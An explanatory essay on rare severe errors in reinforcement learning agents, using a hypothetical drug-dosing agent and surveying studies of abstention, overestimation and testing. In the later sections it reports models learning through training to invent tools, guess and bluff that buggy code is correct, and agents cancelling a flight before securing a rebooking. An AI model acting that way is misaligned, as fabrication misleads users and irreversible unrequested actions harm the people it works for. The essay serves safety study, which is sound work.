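# Rare severe errors in reinforcement learning, and when an AI should act or only advise

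## Sequential decisions, rewards and the choice between acting and advising

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions from numerical rewards. After each action, the agent receives a reward and faces a new situation. Over many repetitions, it learns to favour the actions that have led to more reward, without being told the correct action for each situation. Researchers have applied the method to board games, robot arms and the treatment of patients in intensive care.

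An agent trained by reinforcement learning can do well on average and still make an occasional mistake that wipes out everything it gained. A severe error is a single wrong action that loses many times what a right one gains. Whoever deploys such an agent has to decide how much to leave to it. The agent may act on its own choices, ask a person first in selected cases, or only advise and leave every decision to a person. The best arrangement depends on the agent's training and its mistakes, and can differ from one action to the next, even for the same agent.

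### States, actions, rewards and policies

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the learning problem to three signals that pass between an agent and its environment. The state is the information the agent uses to choose, the action is its choice, and the reward is a single number it receives one step later. Everything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, including the calculation of the reward.

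The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office and has two states, high and low battery charge. On a high charge it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. On a low charge it can also return to its base and recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can it collects. If the battery dies during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward for that step is −3.

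The designer chose those numbers, and the choice matters because it makes one rescue as bad as three cans are good. The textbook's advice is to reward only the result one wants, never the steps that usually lead to it. For example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when that loses the game.

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. "Search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy for the robot. A policy can also involve chance. For instance, the robot might search with 90% probability and otherwise wait.

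The return is the total reward the agent collects over a sequence of decisions. Many tasks divide naturally into such sequences, called episodes, such as one game or one patient's treatment. Where a task has no natural end, the total could grow without limit, so designers usually apply a discount, a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward more the later it arrives. The discount also makes later harms count for less in what the agent learns. With a factor of 0.99, a harm 100 steps from now carries only about 37 percent of the weight of the same harm on the next step.

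The value of a state is the return an agent can expect on average if it starts there and follows a given policy. It can differ a good deal from the immediate reward. In one of the textbook's examples, an agent moves at random over a grid of 25 squares and loses 1 unit whenever it bumps into the edge. The agent earns 10 units when it leaves one special square, but that square's value is only 8.8, because the agent lands next to the edge and will probably bump into it. Another square has a reward of 5 and a value of 5.3, because the agent lands in a better position.

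### The same ideas in symbols

A Markov decision process combines these terms in one mathematical object. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that shares its main title with the textbook, writes it as a list of five things: a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. The survey also assumes that no reward, good or bad, exceeds some fixed size. In this formalism, a severe error can therefore be very bad, but not infinitely bad.

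Sutton and Barto fold transitions and rewards into one function:

p(s′, r | s, a) = the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ and reward r

"Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. This condition is hard to meet in a hospital. If the state includes a patient's current blood pressure but not the drug given two hours ago, two patients who look identical to the agent may respond to the same dose in opposite ways.

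A policy is written π(a | s), the probability of choosing a in state s. With Rₜ₊₁ for the reward that follows the action at step t, the return from step t onwards is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

For a given policy, v(s) is the average of Gₜ when the agent starts in state s, and q(s, a) is that average when it starts in s, takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. The two depend on each other:

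q(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv(s′)], summed over every possible next state and reward

v(s) = Σ π(a | s) q(s, a), summed over the available actions

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, averaged over the possible outcomes. Because both terms are averages, a disaster affects them only in proportion to its probability.

### Why the order of decisions matters

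An action yields a reward and also leads to the state in which the agent makes its next choice. The term γv(s′) is the discounted value of that next state, which would not matter if the decisions were unrelated.

The can-collecting robot is a simple example of this. Searching on a high charge is safe, because the battery never dies during that step. But the search may leave the charge low, and searching again can then strand the robot. The second search is dangerous only because the first one drained the battery. The robot's options also change, because it can recharge only when the charge is low.

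Practical cases have the same structure with higher stakes. A drug given an hour ago is still in the patient's blood and limits how much more is safe now. A software agent that has deleted a folder can no longer repair the files in it. The bad outcome may also appear many steps after the action that caused it, when several other actions seem equally likely to have caused it. An evaluation that scores each decision separately, by its immediate result, will miss these errors.

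### Learning by trial and learning from records

The simplest way to improve a policy is to try actions and average the returns that follow each action in each state. With more visits, each average approaches the true q(s, a), and the agent then shifts its policy towards the actions with higher averages. When there are too many states to list, a neural network or another adjustable formula replaces the table of averages, and its accuracy depends heavily on the choice of formula.

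Learning by trial and error requires that errors be tolerable. In another textbook exercise, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on top of it, and after every fall the pole starts upright again for the next attempt. A patient harmed by a treatment can't be reset to their earlier condition for another attempt.

To avoid this, developers can build a simulator and let the agent make its mistakes there, or use offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from past records without trying actions in the world. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the hope that old data still hold usable information about new tasks, for example because similar situations tend to develop in similar ways.

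Reinforcement learning in medicine relies heavily on existing records. In the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Levine and colleagues write that safety "largely precludes any possibility of online exploration" in healthcare. They describe projects that used MIMIC-III, a set of roughly 60,000 medical records from intensive care, including work on treating sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and using ventilators.

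Records are also difficult to use because they show what happened under the doctors' policy, while developers usually want to find a better one. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that developers must then judge a policy different from the one that produced the data. Off-policy evaluation does this by using past records to estimate how a policy that nobody has used would have performed. One approach builds a model of the patients from the records and runs the new policy inside it. That model is again a simulator, and it lacks whatever the records failed to capture.

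### How likely, how costly, how reversible

When people call an action "risky", they may mean that an error is likely, that it would do a lot of harm, or that nobody could undo it, and they often don't say which. These properties vary independently, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

In the notation above, the likelihood of a mistake depends on the policy and the transition probabilities, which together determine how often the agent reaches a state where the mistake is possible and how often it then makes it. Severity is the return lost compared with a better action. Reversibility depends on which states the agent can still reach afterwards and how much reward it loses in reaching them.

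The robot's dead battery is a serious failure by the standards of its job, but it is fully reversible because the rescue restores the charge to high. In chess, by contrast, every pawn move is irreversible because pawns can't move backwards, but almost all pawn moves do little harm. In practice, an action is irreversible if nobody can later undo its effects without unacceptable harm, effort or expense. A hospital can sometimes reverse an overdose with an antidote and several days of intensive care, but few people would call that undoing it.

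Reversibility is worth assessing separately from the return, because rewards usually stop at the end of an episode and many harms don't. If the return did count everything that happens after an error, it would already include permanent damage, and counting reversibility separately would count the same harm twice. Reversibility also determines what a person can still do on noticing the mistake an hour later, which the return alone does not show. When an action is irreversible, waiting can be valuable in itself because it keeps the other options open.

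### Acting, asking and advising

The idea that control can be shared in degrees comes from underwater engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and looked at how a human operator's work changes with the degree of automation. They proposed a scale of ten levels of automation because, as Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, people at the time tended to think that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but according to the later book, it was never intended to.

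At level 1, the bottom of the scale, the person does everything. The computer lists the options at level 2, narrows them down at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 the computer acts first and reports afterwards, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

Advising corresponds to levels 2 to 4 on the scale, and acting to level 7 and above. An agent that checks with a person only in selected cases is at level 5 for those cases and at level 7 or higher for the rest, so its safety depends mostly on how well it chooses when to ask.

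The scale also assigns a single level of automation to a whole job. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can set the level of automation separately for each. A hospital system might gather and analyse information by itself, recommend a dose, and leave a nurse to operate the pump. Parasuraman and colleagues offered the model as a basis for deciding what to automate and how far. They also cautioned that automation changes what people do, as well as replacing some of it. This applies to advice as much as to action, because a nurse who is given recommended doses approves them instead of working them out.

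Recent schemes for AI agents still rank autonomy in levels, but define each level by the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) names five roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver level is closest to having the agent ask. The agent works alone until it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent for a consequential action, and the user can set the conditions for seeking consent in advance. The paper places the coding agents Devin and SWE Agent at this level. It also lists as an open problem how to keep approvers from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations to sort their own agents by risk, adopts the same five roles and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises.

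All these scales describe who decides and who carries out the decision. But how sure an agent must be before it acts alone depends on how likely, harmful or reversible a mistake would be. The scales don't measure these, so they aren't enough to decide which level an agent should have.

### The imagined dosing agent

Drug dosing is a useful example because it is sequential, the stakes are clear and researchers have built agents that do it. MIT News described one in 2022 that doses propofol, an anaesthetic. Its software has two linked neural networks, an "actor" that decides how much to give at each moment and a "critic" that helps the actor get higher reward. The researchers chose how to penalise an overdose, and they trained the agent on simulated patients with three different rewards. One penalised only overdosing, one discouraged giving any dose at all, and one had no penalties.

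The imagined agent is simpler. It looks after one patient at a time and adjusts a drug every hour. Its state is the patient's measurements and recent doses, and its actions are to raise the dose, lower it or leave it alone. Leaving the dose alone counts as zero. The numbers are these:

- A right change gains 1 unit compared with leaving the dose alone.
- A severe error costs 5,000 units.
- The agent makes a severe error once in 10,000 decisions, on average.
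- An episode has 1,000 decisions.

The numbers are invented and do not describe any real drug, hospital or product. They also leave out the many small mistakes a real agent would make. The return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards over the episode.

The agent could act, ask or advise. If it acts, it changes the pump's setting itself. If it asks, it makes most changes itself but waits for a clinician to agree to the others. If it advises, it shows its proposal on a screen and a clinician sets the pump every time. The reviewer is the person who accepts, changes or rejects a proposal. The list specifies how likely and how harmful a severe error is, but not whether anyone can reverse it. That would depend on the drug and on how soon somebody noticed the error.

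## How maximising reward produces rare severe errors

An agent that maximises reward can make severe errors because its objective permits them, its designers set the wrong penalty for them, or its training data contains no disasters. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, a larger penalty does not help if the agent never encountered a situation in training where the penalty applies. Six mechanisms can cause these errors, alone or together, and each produces a distinct sign in the agent's behaviour or data.

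### A good average with a bad tail

The imagined dosing agent makes 9,999 right changes, worth 1 unit each, for every severe error, which costs 5,000. Its average gain per decision is

0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 5,000 ≈ 0.5 units

Leaving the dose alone gains nothing, so an agent that maximises its average return will keep changing doses as long as severe errors happen less than once in 5,001 decisions. At exactly one in 5,001, the gains and losses cancel out.

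Over an episode of 1,000 decisions the average return is about 500 units, but no single episode ends anywhere near 500. If each decision carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one severe error is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent in 1,000 decisions

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent in 10,000 decisions

About 90.5 percent of episodes therefore end with the full 1,000 units. Another 9 percent contain one severe error and end at −4,001, and the remaining 0.5 percent contain two or more and end at −9,002 or worse. (If errors cluster, fewer patients suffer one, but those who do suffer more of them.)

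The agent has been trained correctly here. Suppose another policy gained 0.4 units on every decision and never made a severe error, so that it returned 400 units in every episode. An agent that maximises the average return would still choose the policy that averages 500. Designers who dislike that choice have to change the objective, for example to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst cases.

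This mechanism makes the return of a typical episode higher than the average return. The dosing agent's median return is 1,000 units, twice its mean. People who watch a few episodes will mostly see typical ones, and a trial of ten episodes has a 37 percent chance of containing no severe error.

### Costs that the reward leaves out

The calculation above assumes that the agent's reward includes the full 5,000-unit loss. If the designers had entered 500 by mistake, the agent would accept about ten times as much risk, because gains and losses would cancel out at one error in 501 decisions. A change with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe error would then appear to gain about half a unit, when it would actually lose about 4.

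*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives the general rule for language models that may answer a question or decline. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs λ. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is more than zero only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

At λ = 0, a wrong answer carries no penalty, so even a wild guess is better than declining. At λ = 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50 percent sure. That threshold rises to 99 percent at λ = 100, a value the paper suggests for medical diagnosis, and would be 99.98 percent at the dosing agent's 5,000.

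Designers rarely leave a cost out of the reward on purpose. The harm may fall on someone else, go unmeasured, or appear only after the episode ends, as kidney damage from a drug dose might.

A sign of this mechanism is that reward rises during training while another outcome people care about gets worse. Detecting this requires tracking a measure that the designers left out of the reward, such as kidney function a month after discharge.

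### Disasters that training misses or the agent forgets

Even if the penalty for a severe error is set correctly, the agent learns nothing from it until such an error happens in training. Suppose the dosing agent estimates the value of a change from 5,000 trials. There is a 61 percent chance that none of the trials contains a severe error, in which case the agent estimates the value at 1 unit when the true value is 0.5. With one error in the sample, the estimate is about 0, and with two it is about −1. None of the possible estimates is close to the true value. A larger penalty would widen the gaps between them but would not make the error occur more often.

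An agent can also forget a disaster it has learned to avoid. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies this in deep Q-networks, an early method in which a neural network trains on stored experience to estimate the value q(s, a) of each action. Once the agent avoids a disaster, it stops producing new examples of it, and the old ones drop out of the store or become a tiny share of it. As the network trains on the remaining data, it overwrites what it had learned about the danger. Its estimates for the dangerous states drift, the agent returns to them, and the cycle repeats. Large penalties don't break the cycle because they disappear along with the examples.

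The simplest test by Lipton and colleagues was a game on a hill. The player moves left or right in small, slightly random steps and gets more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes past the top. They compare this to a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave until it cuts the customer. Going right below a certain height and left above it solves the game. The network quickly learned a good policy, but with more training it collapsed into always moving right, over the edge. On the pole-balancing task, the network also kept failing, eventually at a constant rate.

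Their remedy was a second network, the "fear model", trained on a separate store of states that had led to disaster. On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In the Atari game Seaquest, the fear model raised the score but left the rate of lost lives about the same.

These experiments are a decade old and use toy problems and video games. They show that forgetting can happen, but not how often it happens in current systems. Agents that store their values in a plain table don't forget in this way, and a policy that its developers freeze before use can't forget anything afterwards. The danger is greatest for agents that keep learning while they work. The sign of forgetting in such an agent is a severe error that returns after a long absence, although the environment hasn't changed. For disasters that never occurred in training, developers can check the training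 log. If it contains no examples of a known danger, the agent's good record is little evidence of how it will handle one.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

An agent that maximises value picks the action with the highest estimated value. Every estimate contains some noise, and the highest one is likely to be one that the noise pushed up.

Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average. A single estimate stays below 1.5 with a probability of 0.933, so all ten do with a probability of 0.933¹⁰, or about one half. In the other half of cases, the action with the highest estimate looks more than 1.5 units better than it is. Across all cases, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 1.54 units. The average would be 0.56 with two actions and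 about 2.5 with a hundred.

That mistake is harmless when all ten actions are equally good, but it becomes dangerous when the agent knows some actions less well than others. Maximising then biases the agent towards the actions it has the least evidence about. Suppose nine actions have a true value of 0 and estimates with a standard deviation of only 0.1, because the agent has tried them often. The tenth has a true value of −1 and an estimate with a standard deviation of 2, because the agent has hardly tried it. The bad action then has the highest estimate about 28 percent of the time.

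The error also spreads from state to state. To calculate an action's value, a maximising agent uses the highest estimate in the next state as that state's value. Any overestimate carries back to the earlier state, where picking the highest estimate adds to it. After two such steps with ten actions each, the agent overestimates the value of its chosen action by about 3 units.

An agent that learns by trial and has overestimated an action's value eventually takes the action, gets a disappointing return and lowers the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't try the action during training. Wanjari (2026) explains in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* that a network can assign an arbitrarily high value to an action outside the records, because no data contradict it. The error then persists and spreads through the value updates, and the agent may take the action with full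 confidence once deployed.

Medical records make this worse because doctors avoid treatments they know to be disastrous. The records therefore contain few of the deaths that would have taught the agent to avoid those treatments too, and the most dangerous actions can have the least evidence against them.

Wanjari tested a form of conservative training that subtracts a penalty from the reward for actions far from the recorded data. On a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop without falling, the penalty raised the average score from 80 to 99, where 100 is expert performance, and cut the standard deviation between training runs from about 22 to 5. It made little difference on two other simulated robots. Small errors make the hopping robot fall and end the episode, so the results fit the overestimation explanation, though the experiment did not measure overestimation directly.

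Wanjari also trained the method on sepsis records with 25 treatment choices. The resulting policy looked slightly better than the clinicians' decisions, but only by its own value estimates. This is weak evidence because overestimation inflates those estimates.

For an agent that can act, the simplest check for overestimation is whether its predicted returns are consistently higher than the returns it gets. Offline, nobody observes the real return, so developers have to examine the policy's recommendations instead. A policy is suspect if it often recommends a treatment that similar patients rarely or never received, and more so if its estimated value is unusually high.

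### Misleading records

Records can also mislead an agent about common treatments, because they often omit doctors' reasons for choosing them. If doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, large doses will be associated with more deaths. An agent without a good measure of how sick each patient was may conclude that large doses kill, a problem statisticians call confounding.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) describes a problem with treatment records for septic shock. Patients in septic shock need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Guidelines recommend adjusting treatment to lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when the body is under severe stress, and giving more support when it is high. But doctors also withdraw vasopressors when a dying patient moves to comfort care, and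 these patients often have high lactate too. The records don't label this change of goal, so they may show only a very sick patient and a falling dose.

Ren and Liao call this the palliative confounder. They call the resulting failure "toxic mimicry", in which a model copies the withdrawal of treatment and recommends less support when a patient needs more.

They trained two models on the MIMIC-III intensive care records, using 44 measurements per patient and up to six time steps of four hours each. Both models recommend doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, but they learn in different ways:

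- The Medical Decision Transformer (MedDT) learns to predict the dose the clinician gave. Its inputs include the patient's earlier doses.
- The Historical Causal Transformer (HCT-RL) gets no earlier doses as input. It learns the values of actions, gives extra weight to treatments that are unusual in the records, and lowers its estimates for actions without precedent.

| Test on MIMIC-III | MedDT | HCT-RL |
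|---|---|---|
| Squared error against clinicians' doses (lower means closer imitation) | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Estimated value of the policy (higher is better) | 65.29 | 63.43 |
| Rank correlation between lactate and treatment | −0.67 | +1.00 |
| Response to random changes in creatinine (lower is better) | 0.060 | 0.032 |

MedDT did better on the two usual measures, shown in the top rows. It imitated clinicians far more closely and had a slightly higher value under off-policy evaluation.

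For the lactate test, Ren and Liao set each patient's lactate to each of 15 levels, from low to extremely high, left all other measurements unchanged, and recorded how much treatment each model recommended. HCT-RL recommended more at every step, up to about 10 percent above its starting level. MedDT recommended less as lactate rose, falling to about 15 percent below its starting level at moderate to high lactate and recovering only partly at the extremes.

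Another test lowered the patients' blood pressure, first alone and then together with a faster heart rate and rising lactate. HCT-RL raised vasopressors more steeply in the second, more dangerous situation, while MedDT treated the two almost alike. On MIMIC-IV, a second set of records from the same medical centre, MedDT gave less of the drug when the other signs also worsened than when blood pressure fell alone. Ren and Liao did not report the lactate test on those records.

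The lactate result comes from a single training run of each model, and it combines fluids and vasopressors in one number, so it doesn't show that vasopressors themselves went down. Changing only lactate may also create patients who could not exist. The palliative explanation is plausible, but Ren and Liao inferred it and could not test it by removing comfort-care patients, because they had no labels for them. The two models also differ in so many ways that the study can't show which difference protected HCT-RL.

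MedDT imitates clinicians and does not maximise value. It takes the future return as an input, but it is trained only to match the recorded dose. The model that did learn values passed the lactate test, so the study is not evidence that maximising reward causes toxic mimicry. The study is still relevant because agents that maximise reward learn from the same records, and because off-policy evaluation scored the model with the dangerous response higher.

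Developers can also use the lactate test to look for this mechanism. They change one measurement for which doctors already know the right response, and check whether the dose moves in the right direction. Passing the test does not prove that a policy is good, but a dose that moves in the wrong direction is a clear reason to stop.

### How small errors compound

An agent is most reliable in situations like those it trained on. A small error can put it in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where another error is more likely. Suppose an agent errs once in 1,000 decisions in familiar situations, but once in 10 after its first error, and never returns to familiar situations. It would make about 37 errors on average in 1,000 decisions, compared with one if its error rate had not risen.

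The number of decisions made in unfamiliar states grows faster than the length of the task. In this example, doubling an episode from 100 to 200 decisions roughly quadruples that number, from about 5 to about 19.

The dosing agent could fail in the same way. If it gave a slightly too high dose for several hours, the patient could develop a combination of blood pressure and drug level that doctors would never have allowed. The records contain few similar patients, so the value estimates become noisy and the agent is more likely to pick an action whose value it badly overestimates.

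*Designing for Doubt* (2026) applies this argument to software agents. It argues that uncertainty about one step carries over into the next, and that an early irreversible action can limit later corrections, but it does not measure the effect.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for software agents, contains examples of the second problem. In one, a user asked agents to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. Some agents cancelled first, then found no suitable seat and told the user that the rebooking had failed. The final message was accurate, but the user no longer had a flight. Deleting a database would be a more severe error of the same kind.

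The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act in one task and decline or ask in the other, which differs by a single change, such as a conflicting record or a broken tool. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5 percent of pairs. Newer models have since appeared. Liu and colleagues did not test whether reinforcement learning caused the failures.

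Compounding errors come in runs or become more frequent later in an episode. Tests on recorded situations will miss this pattern, because those situations resulted from the decisions of clinicians or other users. To detect it, a test has to let the agent continue from its own earlier decisions, at least in a simulator.

### Do language models learn to act when they should abstain?

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A right answer earns a reward, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. This is the earlier λ = 0 case, so we would expect such training to make models guess.

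Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this on four small models. They trained each on about 40,000 competition maths problems, then gave it unanswerable questions, such as problems missing a key number. All four models declined to answer less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30 percent of unanswerable word problems before training and 8 percent after.

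Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining those. The same model now declined 85 percent of unanswerable problems. Its accuracy on ordinary problems fell slightly, from 90 to 85 percent on one set of school maths problems. The smallest model barely improved until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30 percent. Because each comparison uses the same model and changes only the training, this is good evidence that the reward causes the guessing, at least for small models that answer questions.

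Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found a similar drop in another family of models, Tülu 3. They tested published versions from successive stages of training, and the models abstained less after the reinforcement learning stage. The benchmark's best-known result, an average fall of 24 percent in reasoning models, is weaker evidence because it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. It compares ordinary models with versions that developers had taught to reason by further training on examples or on another model's output.

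In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment on declining to act, as opposed to declining to answer. They gave a model requests that needed a software tool but provided none, so the right response was to say that the tool was missing. The model invented a tool or its output in 34.8 percent of cases before training and in 90.2 percent after reinforcement learning on tasks with tools. When an irrelevant tool was available, the rate rose from 54.7 to 100 percent. Training on maths alone, without tools, also raised both rates.

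Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause, however. When Yin and colleagues trained the same model to call tools without first writing out its reasoning, the rate with no tool available rose only to 41.4 percent. They conclude that the reasoning step matters most. But the version that reasoned also learned the task much better, with a final reward of 0.45 against 0.28, which may explain some of the difference. The experiment tested only one 7-billion-parameter model on single requests, and calling an invented tool has no real-world effect.

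Other agent experiments found milder problems:

- In *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), agents trained without a penalty for needless tool calls used tools much more on factual questions, but only slightly more on maths.
- In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents learned to pick tools from superficial cues in the prompt. The habit largely disappeared when the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80 percent.
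- In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model had to ask questions until it knew which object a user meant. In one training run it gradually stopped asking second questions, and by the end it answered after one question in 84 percent of the cases that needed two or three. It still earned a reward of 0.881, while the best method reached 0.940, so the reward gave little hint of how much had gone wrong.

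A needless search or a missed question usually does little harm. None of these experiments measures whether reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to do something severe and irreversible, so the claim that it does is still an inference from much smaller mistakes.

The direction of the effect depends on what the reward pays for. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when training teaches a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, the model says whether a program is correct. Tests can confirm a bug but can't prove that there is none, so the reward pays a fixed amount b for every verdict of "correct", true or not. A verdict of "buggy" pays r, but only if the model also supplies an input on which the program fails, and it manages that with probability p. On a program with a bug, bluffing pays b and honesty pays pr on average. Honesty should therefore survive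 if

pr / b > 1

One model found a working input 73.5 percent of the time when it tried. For that model, the reward for the honest verdict, "buggy", has to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff. Across seven set-ups, no run above the threshold ended in bluffing, while runs well below it did. Raising the reward for "buggy" further did not help, and at three times the threshold, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. The models were small and the tasks artificial, but the result gives designers a threshold to calculate before training starts.

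Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to ask for missing information. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, rewarded a small model for declining unanswerable questions and explaining what was missing, and it got better at both. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, did something similar with agents that write software and database queries. They removed three to five essential pieces of information from each task and let the agent ask a simulated person for them. Leading models of early 2026 rarely asked well. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 percent of the database tasks when given full information, but 39 percent when it had to ask for what was missing.

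Trinh and colleagues then trained a model with 32 billion parameters, giving it 0.3 points for each useful question and deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something general about noticing missing information. But every task in the benchmark requires questions, so the experiment can't show whether the trained model would avoid asking them when it already has all the information it needs.

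## Estimating how often severe errors happen

The dosing agent's rate of one severe error in 10,000 decisions is assumed for the example. Developers of a real agent have to estimate the rate, ideally before any patient depends on the agent. This is hard because a good agent makes few errors to count, and an agent that makes none during a test could still make them often enough in use to be harmful.

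### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a tester sees no failures, any p that makes this chance smaller than 5 percent is implausible. The largest p that remains plausible satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

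p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. This is called the rule of three. Showing that a rate is under 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is under 1 in a million takes about 3 million. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when many surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths.

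An agent with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a severe error. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 285,000. A test that allows one failure needs about 47,000 trials for the same confidence.

The dosing agent has an easier target, because it does more good than harm at any severe error rate below 1 in 5,001. Showing that its rate is below this limit takes about 15,000 decisions without a severe error. The agent's true rate is half the limit, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing that many decisions without a severe error, so this test would usually fail to show that the agent is worth using.

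The assumption most likely to be wrong is that errors are independent. The dosing agent makes 30,000 decisions on 30 patients. If its errors come from something unusual about a patient, the decisions for that patient tend to go wrong together, and the tester should count patients rather than decisions. If none of the 30 patients is harmed, the tester can conclude only that the agent harms fewer than about 10 percent of patients.

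*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, points out that the same arithmetic applies to subgroups. If only 300 of the 30,000 trials involved patients with failing kidneys, the bound for those patients is 1 percent. A record with no severe errors is also weak evidence if nobody looked for them properly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report of "no serious adverse effects" to check how thorough the search was and how long it lasted.

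### The bound is not the best guess

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue against using the bound 3/n as the failure rate in a decision, even as a precaution. One of their examples is a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the bound is 1.8 percent. The old agent's known risk was 0.15 percent, so anyone who treated the bound as the new agent's risk would reject the new agent without any evidence against it.

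Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior, which describes how likely each possible rate seemed before the trial, and update it with the results. If the prior is centred on the old agent's risk, the 167 patients without an event lower the expected risk to 0.022 percent.

Their other example concerns Smith's newborn daughter, who was the first to test positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the supposedly cautious rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate made this serious illness look less likely. Her chance of having it came out at 1.8 percent, compared with 5.3 percent using the expected rate.

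The expected rate is therefore the right input for calculating average gain and loss, while the bound describes which rates the test has ruled out. But when the data contain no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. In the contrast example, Winkler and colleagues found that different priors, all meant to be neutral, gave upper limits from almost zero to 1.8 percent. A new kind of agent has no predecessor whose record could supply a better prior.

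### Right once and right every time

Many tests of AI systems try each case only once, which can hide unreliable performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average was 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Given several tries, the same models could solve every group, so they had the ability but used it unreliably.

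Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. The benchmark is also far too small to measure how often rare errors happen. Even a perfect score on 544 independent questions would only put the failure rate below about 1 in 180.

Repetition matters most when a model chooses its output partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models trained to refuse them. One model with 8 billion parameters gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each once with its most likely wording. When Angell and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests.

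### Testing where failures are likely

Random testing spends nearly all its trials on situations the agent handles easily. Importance sampling concentrates the trials on dangerous situations and then corrects for having done so. Each failure counts with the weight

how often the situation occurs in practice / how often it occurs in the test

Suppose 1 percent of the dosing agent's decisions concern patients with failing kidneys, and that it makes a severe error in 1 in 100 of these decisions and nowhere else. Its overall rate is then 1 in 10,000. A tester with a good simulator runs 1,000 trials, half of them on kidney patients, and sees about 5 errors. These patients are 50 times as common in the test as in practice, so each error has a weight of 1/50, or 0.02:

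5 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.0001

Random testing would need about 50,000 trials to produce the same 5 errors.

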